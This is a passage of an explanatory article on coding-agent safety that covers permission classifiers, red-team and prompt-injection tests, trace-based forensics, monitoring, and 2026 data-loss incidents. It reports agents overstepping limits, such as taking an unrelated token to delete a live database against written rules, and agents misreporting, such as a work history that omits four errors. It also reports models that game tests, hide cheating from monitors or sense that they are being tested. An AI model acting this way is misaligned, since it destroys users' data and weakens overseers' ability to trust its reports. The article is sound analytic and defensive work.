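So about one block in six would be justified. That share stays between 15% and 19% across the whole uncertainty interval for the miss rate. It depends much more on the assumed rate of dangerous actions. If one action in 100 were dangerous, 68% of blocks would be justified, and if one in 10,000 were, 2% would be.

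Five false alarms for every dangerous action caught is tolerable if a false alarm only makes the agent try another approach, as it usually does in auto mode. It would be worse if every block went to a person, who would soon learn that blocks are usually mistakes. The classifier would also let through 17 dangerous actions among the same 100,000.

OpenAI reports that its own reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions in a synthetic test. The two companies' numbers come from different cases, so they can't show which product is safer.

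### Comparing flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

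The difficulty is that both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the flagging may have worked differently in the two modes. Here is an invented example in which the modes are equally dangerous:

| Mode | All sessions | Sessions with serious harm, all flagged | Flagged sessions | Harm rate among flagged sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 10,000 | 63 | 1,000 | 6.3% |
| Auto | 10,000 | 63 | 2,625 | 2.4% |

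This would happen if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, perhaps because those sessions run longer and contain more commands. The bias could equally run the other way and hide part of auto mode's advantage. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the total number of sessions in each mode, which would help to settle the question.

Users had also chosen their own mode, perhaps according to the risk of the task. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many users do this, manual sessions will have more serious accidents simply because users do their riskier work in them. A fair comparison would assign the mode at random for similar tasks.

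### Outside tests

Anthropic commissioned two outside groups to attack the system before the change. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier against some of these attacks, its miss rate across all of them fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on a set of attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had been given.

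Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The classifier can explain little of this result, because Claude models resisted all but 0.09% of attempts even with permission checks bypassed. Ten attempts at one scenario are also less informative than attempts at ten different scenarios. If we count only the 72 scenarios, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

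Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that it missed 11% of dangerous commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. Later in August, he reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way past auto mode, and agreed with Rehberger that agents at risk of attack should run in a sandbox.

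Independent researchers have obtained far worse results by giving agents ambiguous requests. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April, before it became the default. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling jobs or cleaning up old files, in which the goal was clear but its extent was not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. One reason was that 37% of all the actions that changed something were edits to files inside the project, which skip the classifier. Among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70% of those that went too far and blocked 32% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the kind of task and don't regard the two results as contradictory.

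Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the test in November on newer versions of three products:

| Product | Unauthorised actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code (from the Chinese company Alibaba) | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

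On these tasks, the checkers blocked unauthorised actions about as often as authorised ones, so their decisions were of little use. The samples are small. When the researchers resubmitted Claude Code's 24 unauthorised actions to its classifier, it missed 10 in one run and 16 in another.

It would be unfair to blame the checkers for all of these errors. Of the 143 unauthorised actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, for example, the user asks for old experiment files to be deleted without saying whose, and the answer key permits deleting only the user's own. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, Claude Code's miss rate on its 24 actions fell from 67% to 8%, and its rate of false blocks fell from 42% to 2%. The agents also proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 new runs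 with the rules stated. Stronger checking models didn't reliably help.

The added rules came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy user's instructions often won't be. Still, the result shows that users can contribute something a classifier can't, because they know whose files they meant. Anthropic's experiment could not measure this advantage, because its planted commands were dangerous whatever the user intended.

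Users have no such advantage when the harm is inside a program they haven't read. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which a user asks an agent to run a tool that also secretly deletes or overwrites a file. With auto mode checking the commands, the file was lost or damaged in 62.7% of the tasks. (The researchers ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, so this is a test of the design more than of Anthropic's own model.)

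The researchers propose running a command in isolation before deciding whether to allow it. Their system takes a snapshot of an isolated container, runs the command there with the network off, and gives another model a short report of the files that changed and the connections the program attempted. If that model flags the command, the system restores the snapshot. When the researchers used this system in place of the classifier in Claude Code, the share of tasks in which harm occurred fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. The system blocked only 2% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. A program that detects the container or delays its harm could still get through.

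### When to check by hand

Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode for everything. The August announcement advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who was carefully approving every action.

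This advice seems to conflict with Anthropic's experiment, in which people refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. It makes sense if an engineer checking a few changes to a live database reads more carefully than a tester on a fiftieth prompt, which seems likely. But the experiment measured how people ordinarily click through prompts, and none of these studies measured how many dangerous commands a careful engineer would catch.

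## What can a record of the run show afterwards?

Suppose the deletion function passed every check and deleted half the files on the office's shared drive. Somebody will want to know which files are gone, why the agent deleted them and whether it could happen again. The trace is usually the best evidence, but it contains only what the software recorded during the run.

### What a trace contains

An ordinary log lists events in chronological order. A trace also records which events belong together. It consists of spans, each describing one operation, with a start time, an end time and a reference to the larger operation it was part of. An agent's whole run is one span, and each model call or tool call is a smaller span inside it.

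Many companies already collect spans from their websites and databases using OpenTelemetry, an open standard. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends the standard to agents. It defines common names for operations, so that one program can read traces from many agents. For example, "invoke_agent" is the name for a run, "chat" for a call to a model and "execute_tool" for a tool call. The conventions are still in development and may change.

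A simplified trace of the deletion might look like this, with the length of each span in seconds:

```
14:02:00  invoke_agent cleanup      84
14:02:00    chat                     3   asks to run "ls -l"
14:02:03    execute_tool shell       0   312 files, office -> /mnt/office
14:02:03    chat                     8   asks to write cleanup.py
14:02:11    execute_tool write_file  0   done
14:02:11    chat                     2   asks to run "python3 cleanup.py"
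14:02:13    execute_tool shell      69   no output, exit code 0
14:03:22    chat                     2   tells the user it has finished
```

At 14:02:03 the agent received a list of the folder's contents, in which an arrow marks `office` as a link to another drive. The agent then wrote a function that follows links. The code alone doesn't show that the agent had this information, which changes the diagnosis because a better list of files would not have helped.

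The script then ran for 69 seconds, which is suspiciously long for 312 files. It finished with exit code 0, which means it reported no error, so a dashboard that counts errors would show a successful run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes this as a general difficulty with agents. An ordinary program often stops with an error where it fails, while an agent can carry on after a bad decision whose effects appear many steps later.

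This trace doesn't list the lost files, because the harness started the script but did not record what happened inside it. To get the list, somebody would have had to configure the operating system beforehand to log every deletion. The same goes for network connections that a script opens.

Even the right-hand column of the example is optional. OpenTelemetry's conventions make the model's instructions and the messages it receives and writes "opt-in", and warn that they are likely to contain personal information. Without them, an investigator would know that the agent called a model four times and made three tool calls, one of which lasted 69 seconds, but would have little idea why. A company therefore has to decide before an accident whether to store everything, including any passwords the agent reads, or risk having a trace that shows very little about why the agent acted as it did.

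The conventions also cover versions. One field holds the name of the model the harness requested, such as "gpt-4", and another holds the exact model that answered, such as "gpt-4-0613". A third holds the version of the agent. If an agent starts deleting the wrong files, these fields can help establish whether the model or the software around it had recently changed.

A chronological log may not show which steps depended on which. If an agent reads twenty files and then writes a wrong date into a settings file, the order of the steps doesn't show where the date came from. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) converts such logs into graphs that connect each action to the data it used and produced. An investigator can then start from the wrong date and follow the connections back. The system can also overlay the graphs of several runs to find where they differ.

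### Running it again

A programmer looking for a fault usually wants to watch it happen again. An ordinary program does the same thing whenever it receives the same inputs, so an exact replay requires a record of every input that might differ next time, including the contents of files, replies from the network, the time and any random numbers. If the program does several things at once, the record must also include the order in which the processor switched between them.

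The debugging tool rr, which began at Mozilla, records all this for programs on Linux. During a replay, it gives the program the stored results instead of carrying out its requests again. The deletion function would therefore make the same requests as in the first run, but no files would be deleted.

Replay also lets a debugger step backwards. The debugger returns to an earlier snapshot and replays forward until just before the point of interest. It can't simply run the program in reverse, because the program overwrites old values as it runs. A programmer could stop at the first deletion on the shared drive and step back to the moment when `is_dir()` returned true for the link. With an ordinary debugger, the programmer would have to guess in advance where to stop.

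A call to a language model breaks this scheme. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random. A request can include a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely to return same result". Differences in how the provider's computers divide up the work can change the rounding of numbers, and occasionally a word. The provider may also have replaced the model. The harness therefore has to store each answer when it first arrives:

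```python
def ask_model(prompt):
    if replaying:
        return log.next_answer()
    answer = model(prompt)
    log.save(answer)
    return answer
```

Using the model's stored answers, the harness can repeat the run exactly, which is enough to find a fault in the harness or in code the agent wrote. This replay can't show whether a different instruction would have prevented the deletion. If a programmer adds "leave other drives alone" to the prompt, the stored answer is still a reply to the old prompt, so the rest of the run needs new calls to the model.

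One new run also proves little. If the agent leaves the shared drive alone this time, the new instruction may have worked, or the agent may have touched the drive in only one run in ten even before the change. To tell which, the programmer has to run the agent repeatedly from the same starting point, both with and without the new instruction.

That requires copies of the agent's environment at that moment, which are harder to make than copies of its files. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) points out that popular agent tools run inside containers that they must stop, save and restart to make a copy. This loses anything in memory, such as a half-finished calculation. *Planarian* (2026) saves versions of both the local and remote environments, and notifies the agent when somebody has restored an earlier version. This avoids a problem with Claude Code's checkpoints, where an agent can keep working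 from a conversation about changes that no longer exist.

### Reversible traces

*Shepherd* (Yu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) combines the trace with the snapshots. It records every model call, tool call and change to the agent's surroundings as an entry in a branching history modelled on Git, the program most programmers use to track versions of their code. A person or a supervising agent can restore the agent and its surroundings as they were at any entry and start a new branch from there.

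A branch is quick to create because it stores only what changes after the split. For a 5.8-gigabyte environment, Shepherd created a branch in 143 milliseconds, while a full copy took 53 seconds. Creating ten branches to try alternatives to one bad decision would therefore take about 1.4 seconds.

Shepherd logs each action twice, once when the agent issues it and once when the result arrives. An investigator who finds a request to delete a file but no result knows that the deletion may not have happened, and can check. A supervising agent that reads the log during the run can also block an action in the time between the two entries.

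How far an investigator can undo an action depends on its kind:

| Kind of action | Examples | What Shepherd can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Changes to files in the sandbox | Restore the earlier state |
| Compensable | Changes to a database | Run a compensating action that the user has supplied |
| Irreversible | Emails, calls to a model | Keep a record |

"Reversible" applies only to what Shepherd controls. If the link led to a drive outside the sandbox and the agent deleted files there, going back to an earlier entry would not restore them.

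Yu and colleagues also used the system to test explanations for failures. One of their programs reads the traces of failed runs, proposes a change to the agent's workflow, and replays each run from the first point where the change would make a difference. The program beat earlier methods of improving agents by up to 11 percentage points on standard coding tests and took up to 58% less time. Replaying a run gives much better evidence about the cause of a failure than an opinion based on reading the trace, because it tests whether a change based on the explanation improves the result.

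### Finding the step that went wrong

Most research on automatic diagnosis tries to identify the earliest decisive error, roughly the first mistake whose correction would have led to success. People can disagree about which mistake that is. In the deletion example, the agent could have saved the shared drive by asking the user about the link at 14:02:03, writing a safer function, or checking which files the script would delete before running it. Most people would probably blame the function, but someone who thinks an agent should always ask about links would blame the earlier failure to ask.

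Early attempts to identify the cause of a failure automatically had poor results. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents worked together. The best automatic method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. Three experts had each spent 23 to 31 hours labelling the failures by hand, or 20 to 30 minutes of expert time per failure.

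*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find every error in a trace, including errors that did not cause a failure. Its 148 traces, in a format based on OpenTelemetry, contained 841 errors. The best model of the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% when it had to give both the type and the location of each error. Some traces were too long for the models to take in at once.

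Those models are now old, and their poor results were also partly due to how they were asked. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* had a model judge each span separately instead of reading the whole trace at once. The same model located errors several times as accurately this way.

Another improvement is to let the model investigate. *Verifying the Verifiers* gave models a sandbox where they could run the code and tests from failed software tasks, and asked them why each task had failed. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Human experts agreed with one another at 0.929, and the best model, GPT-5.2 Codex, came close at 0.833. But sorting failures by cause is easier than finding the exact step. Weaker models also tended to attribute failures to a defective task when the agent was at fault.

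Research on finding the exact step that caused a failure needs many failed runs with known causes. *Who&When Pro* (2026) creates them by replaying a successful run exactly up to some step, inserting an error there, and letting the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the cases in which the inserted error turned success into failure, so the cause is certain. This produced 12,326 failed runs.

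*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reported locating the decisive step in 88.5% of these manufactured failures, using the runs whose traces were text. Its method learns from labelled examples which words and word fragments distinguish the faulty step from the others in the same run, and is not a language model. On natural failures from another collection, TraceElephant, the same method found the step in only 27.1%.

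Part of this gap comes from the length of the runs. A random guess was right 31% of the time on the manufactured failures, which had about six steps each, and 9% of the time on the natural ones, which had about 27. Inserted errors may also be recognisable by their form. When Duan and colleagues hid the words that carried the content, the method still found 86.8% of the inserted errors. When they tested it on agent systems it had not trained on, it found 49.0%, slightly less than the 49.4% that always blaming the last step would have found. The high score is therefore weak evidence about how well the method would diagnose accidents in a new system.

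A short list of likely faulty steps is more useful than a single guess. In a third collection, of 126 natural failures with about nine steps each, the method's first guess was right 37.5% of the time, but the faulty step was among its top three guesses 77.8% of the time. Three random guesses would have included it 34.6% of the time. The language models in Duan and colleagues' comparison were all fairly small and older, so the leading models of late 2026 may well do better.

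Runs of coding agents are often much longer. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) includes 86 failed runs on hard programming tasks, averaging about 120 steps. The critical error often came in the middle or later, after the agent had spent a long time gathering information. At least two of three human annotators agreed on a label for 91.9% of these runs, so people can usually settle on a cause.

The automatic answer is often wrong, so it helps if a person can check it. *AgentRx*, from Microsoft, works out constraints that a run should satisfy and checks them step by step. It logs each violation with the evidence for it, and a model uses the log to choose the critical step. For the deletion, a constraint might be that the agent changes nothing outside the chosen folder. The log would then show the first violation, provided that the trace contained the deletions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises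 teams to keep people involved in deciding what caused a failure, and these results support that advice.

### Searching thousands of runs

Diagnosis starts with a failure somebody has noticed. A company may also want to find problems nobody has reported, but it can't do this by hand. If its agents run 10,000 sessions a day and a person needs ten minutes to read one, reading a single day's sessions would take about 1,700 hours.

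Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, lets a user ask a question in ordinary words, such as "Where did the agent delete something it had not created?" A model reads the transcripts and returns the runs that seem to match, with the relevant passages. Inspect Scout, a similar tool, applies "scanners" to a collection of transcripts. A scanner can be a text pattern or a question for a model. Searching for the word "unlink" costs little and gives the same result every time, but it misses deletions that use another command. A model can recognise these, but it costs more to run and makes some mistakes.

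Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used Docent in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a project that ran agents 21,730 times on nine standard tests. They found that some agents searched for the test on Hugging Face, a website where researchers publish data, instead of solving the task. An agent that finds the answers this way may get a high score, and somebody who looked only at the score would think the agent was skilled.

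A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the tool may have missed what was there. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform that coding agents built for an operator with no formal training in software engineering. Before trusting a passing test, she recreated the failure it was supposed to detect and confirmed that the test then failed. A team could check its search similarly by inserting a few known bad runs among its transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

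AI companies have reason to read the records of their own coding agents, because their staff often use new models before anyone else. Such records have supplied some of the evidence on permission classifiers, including the 52 overeager actions on which Anthropic tested auto mode. OpenAI and Anthropic also use models to monitor their internal agents. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this monitoring works. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

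The share of sessions a monitor reads is by itself a poor guide to how many serious incidents it catches. A monitor that reads 99% of sessions and recognises 60% of the serious incidents in them will catch about 59% of all serious incidents, and reading the last 1% of sessions would hardly help. To judge the monitor, an outsider would need its miss rate, which companies can estimate only by planting incidents or finding missed ones some other way.

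The harm also determines how much a delay matters. A monitor that reads a session half an hour after it ends is too late to stop a script that empties a shared drive in 69 seconds. But if the agent has copied a password to a public website, half an hour may be soon enough to change the password before anybody uses it. The monitor might also stop the same agent from repeating its mistake on the next user's computer.

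### Gaps in the record

Ferris and Bonilla found that the healthcare platform's monitoring was unreliable. Several monitors checked that steps in making a backup had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result. If ten of 100 checks never start and 88 of the other 90 pass, such a report will show a pass rate of 98%, although only 88% of the checks have passed.

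A monitor that can act on its conclusions can do much more damage when it is wrong than one that only reports them. On the same platform, a monitor misclassified a long-running job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service.

An agent may also be able to change the record. Claude Code keeps its session record in a file on the user's machine, and an agent running there with the user's privileges may be able to edit or delete it. This can happen by accident. An agent that mistakenly empties the user's home folder will destroy the evidence of its mistake if the record is stored there.

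The usual protection is to send each entry to another machine at once, where the agent can add entries but not change them. Engineers can also make changes detectable by storing a fingerprint with each entry. They calculate the fingerprint from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint:

```
fingerprint(n) = hash(entry(n) + fingerprint(n − 1))
```

If somebody alters entry 40, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. Somebody who controls the whole file could recalculate them all, so a copy of the latest fingerprint must be kept elsewhere. The method can't detect an entry that was false when the software wrote it, or an event that the software never logged.

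For this reason, the harness should write the record, not the agent. *Harness as a Language* (2026) gives an example from tests in which one agent handed tasks to others and asked each for a history of what it had done. One of these agents hit four errors while working on an email inbox, but its history mentioned none of them and implied that the inbox had contained nothing to mark. The task was still graded as passed, so neither the grade nor the history gave any reason to look further.

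### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a trace may include it. This reasoning can help an investigator tell an overeager deletion from an honest mistake, since the commands would be identical in both cases. The deletion was overeager if the agent wrote "the office folder is a link, but the user wants as much space as possible", but an honest mistake if it wrote "all of these are local files".

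But the model also generates the reasoning, which need not match what the model does. Deshpande and colleagues include a trace in which an agent wrote that it would now call a search agent with a detailed task, but the code it produced only printed the task on the screen. An investigator who read only the reasoning would believe a search had taken place.

That mismatch is easy to spot because the trace also contains the code. It is much harder to tell when the model left out its real reason. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), of Anthropic, tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was C. If a model switched to C when given the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude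 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

Both models are old, and multiple-choice questions need little reasoning, so a model can easily use a hint without writing about it. A model that needs many written steps to plan a complicated action is less able to leave things out. The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to coding agents in general. The experiment does show that a trace can contain an innocent explanation for an action that had a different cause. Its method is also useful to investigators, who can remove the suspected cause, rerun the model from the same point, and compare what it does.

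Reading a model's reasoning still catches a good deal of misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. They report that a monitor caught far more of the cheating when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. When they trained the model to avoid reasoning that the monitor flagged, it often went on cheating but stopped writing about it. A company that penalises a model for such reasoning may therefore lose its best evidence of bad behaviour without stopping it.

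A model may also behave differently if it suspects somebody is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a leading model very often considered whether it was being tested during tests of its behaviour. A clean trace from such a test is therefore weaker evidence of what the model would do with a real shared drive. Traces from ordinary work are better evidence of this, but they cover only situations that have already come up, and some of the worst situations may be rare.

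## Which checks could have stopped the failures that have happened?

A few people who lost data when an agent destroyed it have published the command it ran, how long the damage took and what data they recovered. These details are enough to work out which checks might have prevented the loss.

Accounts of three accidents from 2026 are detailed enough to judge which checks could have stopped them. The best documented is the loss of a company's database in April, because both the company and its hosting provider wrote about it. The accounts of the July and September accidents each come from one developer's Reddit post, so they deserve more caution.

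This section leaves out a well-known story that an AI agent deleted a Swedish reality series. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* repeated a newspaper's claim, from unnamed sources, that an agent had wiped the finished edit from a server in October. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. TV4 has a reputation to protect, but nobody has published a command or a log, or even explained what the supposed agent was doing there.

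Three kinds of failure can contribute to an accident. In a failure of reading, nobody spotted a danger that was visible in the code or the command. In a failure of permission, the agent did something the user hadn't asked for and nothing blocked it. In a failure of confinement, the agent had access to things its task didn't require.

### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage their bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened on April 24, 2026. Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test version of the live system. It met a login problem and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, a kind of virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It looked for an access token, which works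 like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent Railway a request containing this instruction:

```
volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")
```

The volume held the live database. Nine seconds later the database was gone, along with the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

The only thing to review here was a command, and anyone who read it would have known that it deleted a volume. The ID didn't show that the volume was the live one, but a reader could have refused anyway because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, which makes this a failure of permission. Crane had given the agent written rules against destructive commands, but they did not stop it. Crane does not mention whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. Claude Code's classifier would probably have blocked the request, since nothing in the task called for a deletion,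 but it misses some overeager actions of this kind.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane calls this a confession. The explanation fits the events, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the agent wrote it afterwards in answer to an angry question.

An ordinary sandbox might not have helped. It could have blocked the request if Railway was not on its list of approved hosts, but a task in a staging environment at Railway might well have needed that connection. Claude Code's sandbox, under its default settings, would probably also have let the agent read the file containing the token.

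Confinement failed at the token, which Crane had created to add and remove web domains without knowing that it could also delete volumes. Crane complains that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side: customers could already limit a token to one workspace or one project, but the website didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be right, because limiting a token to one project restricts where it works but not what it can do there. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token limited to that service could presumably still have deleted its database. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains.

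PocketOS first restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable, but Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster.

### A live database mistaken for a scratch one

In July 2026 a developer was reworking some pages of a personal website with Claude Opus 5. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), summarises the developer's account in Russian. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems by itself. At some point it ran a command of this form:

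```
prisma migrate diff ...
    --shadow-database-url <address of the live database>
```

Prisma is a tool that manages the structure of a database. A "diff" is a comparison and normally changes nothing, but to make this one Prisma needs a scratch database, called the shadow database. It empties the scratch database and rebuilds its structure from the project's stored history of changes. The agent had supplied the live database as the scratch one, so Prisma emptied all 22 tables. The stored history was also out of date, so the tables for blog posts and access keys disappeared altogether.

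The mistake was visible in the command but understandably missed, because only somebody who knows what Prisma does to a shadow database would recognise it. A permission prompt would probably have made little difference, because the developer had asked for database problems to be fixed and the command looked like a harmless step towards that. A simple rule could have refused any command that gives the live database's address for the shadow database, but somebody would have had to foresee the mistake to write the rule.

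Antipov puts much of the blame on the agent's access to the live database. Read-only access would have stopped the reset, but it would also have prevented the repairs the developer wanted. If the agent had worked on a copy, it could have made the repairs without putting the live database at risk. Backups and other surviving sources restored much of the data, but the developer had to rebuild and refill parts of the site.

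Sometimes the fault is much easier to see. *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, a copy of another Reddit post, describes an agent that was tidying an old project and ran this:

```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The last item, `~/`, means the user's entire home folder. Anybody who knows the shell and reads to the end of the line will see the problem. A dangerous path is harder to spot when the command contains a variable in its place. This may have happened in the case Tom's Hardware reported in *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, which attributes the loss to a "fatal variable collision".

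### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

The accident of September 2026 is a real case like the example of the function that deletes old files. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian report whose title means "I broke something", says that a developer had asked Claude Code to copy the files of a program for analysing stock options, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten of eleven jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", the copy used for testing.

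*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the agent wrote a script to delete the old mirror because the existing script couldn't update it in place. The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, and the new script followed them into the live project. It deleted 55,550 files, according to its log. The developer worked out that 7,332 of these belonged to the mirror, which leaves 48,218 from the live project. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss, and the developer's post is no longer on Reddit.

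A permission prompt would have been little use, since rebuilding the mirror required deleting the old one. Even a full list of the files to be deleted could have looked right, because the path to a file reached through a junction starts with the name of the mirror's folder. The number of files to be deleted would have been a better clue, since it was more than seven times the number in the mirror. A reviewer who knew that the mirror contained junctions could have caught the fault by asking how the script handled them.

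The main failure was inadequate confinement. The task required permission to change the mirror, but the script could also change the live project. Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not run directly on Windows, and it might not have prevented the deletions even if it did. The default settings would have allowed every deletion if the developer had started the agent in a folder containing both the mirror and the live project.

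The script also damaged the project's Git repository, which held earlier versions of the files. According to InternetUA, Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer had no current copy on another machine, as many replies on Reddit pointed out.

### How long a person has to react

To stop an action, a person has to notice it, understand that something is wrong and interrupt the agent. At PocketOS the agent made the deletion with one request, and stopping the agent a second later would not have recalled it. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is quick for a person, but the deletion took only about nine seconds.

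In September there was a little more time to intervene. The script deleted about 540 files a second on average, so stopping it after 30 seconds would have lost about 16,000 files and saved the other 39,000 or so. But anyone watching would have expected deletions, and would have needed some sign that these were the wrong files. The developer learned this only when the agent reported the damage, after the script had finished.

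Antipov gives a figure of ten minutes for the July accident but doesn't separate the reset from the work around it. Emptying 22 small tables should take seconds, so the developer may have had no better chance of stopping it than Crane had. In both July and September, the agent itself stopped and told the developer about the damage, although Abdelwahab writes that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going.

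Some deletions are slower. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post by Saw_Moe on Google's developer forum, the agent explained that a delete command had been running for more than 16 minutes. A person watching could have stopped it and might have saved a good part of the work. Relying on this would be unwise, since a faster disk or a shorter command would leave no time to intervene.

### Backups and narrower credentials

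A service can also give people more time by delaying deletion. Railway did this on its website, where a deleted volume stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but not for requests sent directly by a program, such as the one from PocketOS's agent. The lack of a delay was a problem even before the accident. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asks for help with a volume deleted on April 13, eleven days before the accident, and a Railway employee explains that the same type of request deletes data immediately and permanently. Nothing in the thread suggests that an AI was involved.

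Railway announced on May 1, in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), that the 48-hour window would apply to these requests as well. Crane had needed 10 minutes to raise the alarm. Railway now also emails the customer a link for cancelling the deletion, as its staff explain in the thread *Detached volumes can't be deleted*. The customer who started the thread, meirelon, had seen the deleted volumes still listed, assumed that the requests had failed and kept repeating them. This confusion is a minor drawback compared with being able to undo a disastrous deletion.

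Crane asked for a different check, a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as one sent by text message or email. (Crane also suggests typing the volume's name, but an agent could do that.) A text or email confirmation would have stopped the deletion at PocketOS if somebody had read the message properly. A delay, by contrast, works even if nobody is paying attention at the time, as long as somebody notices the loss within two days.

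| Accident | Reading the command or script | Answering a permission prompt | Limiting the agent's access | A current backup elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April | Would have revealed a deletion, but not of what | Good chance, because nobody had asked for a deletion | Would have worked, with a token for domains only | Eventually restored everything |
| Emptied database, July | Would have worked for a reader who knew Prisma | Poor chance, because the command looked harmless | Would have worked, with a copy of the database | Restored much of the data |
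| Deleted project, September | Would have worked for a reader who thought of junctions | Poor chance, because the task required a deletion | Would have worked, with access to the mirror only | Would have worked, but there was none |

Limiting access would have prevented all three losses without anybody having to recognise a dangerous command. The developers would have had to set the limits in advance, and at PocketOS the right kind of token does not seem to have existed. Backups would have helped whatever caused the loss, including a failed disk or a human mistake. Access limits and backups probably mattered more in these cases than closer reading or another prompt.

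A backup protects against an agent's mistakes only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. PocketOS's ordinary backups were in the volume that the agent deleted, and the September developer's old versions were in the project that the script emptied.

Backups cannot undo a leak, however. If an agent publishes a customer list, restoring a backup does not make the list private again. To prevent the leak, a check has to stop the agent before it publishes the list.

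### Accidents that did not happen

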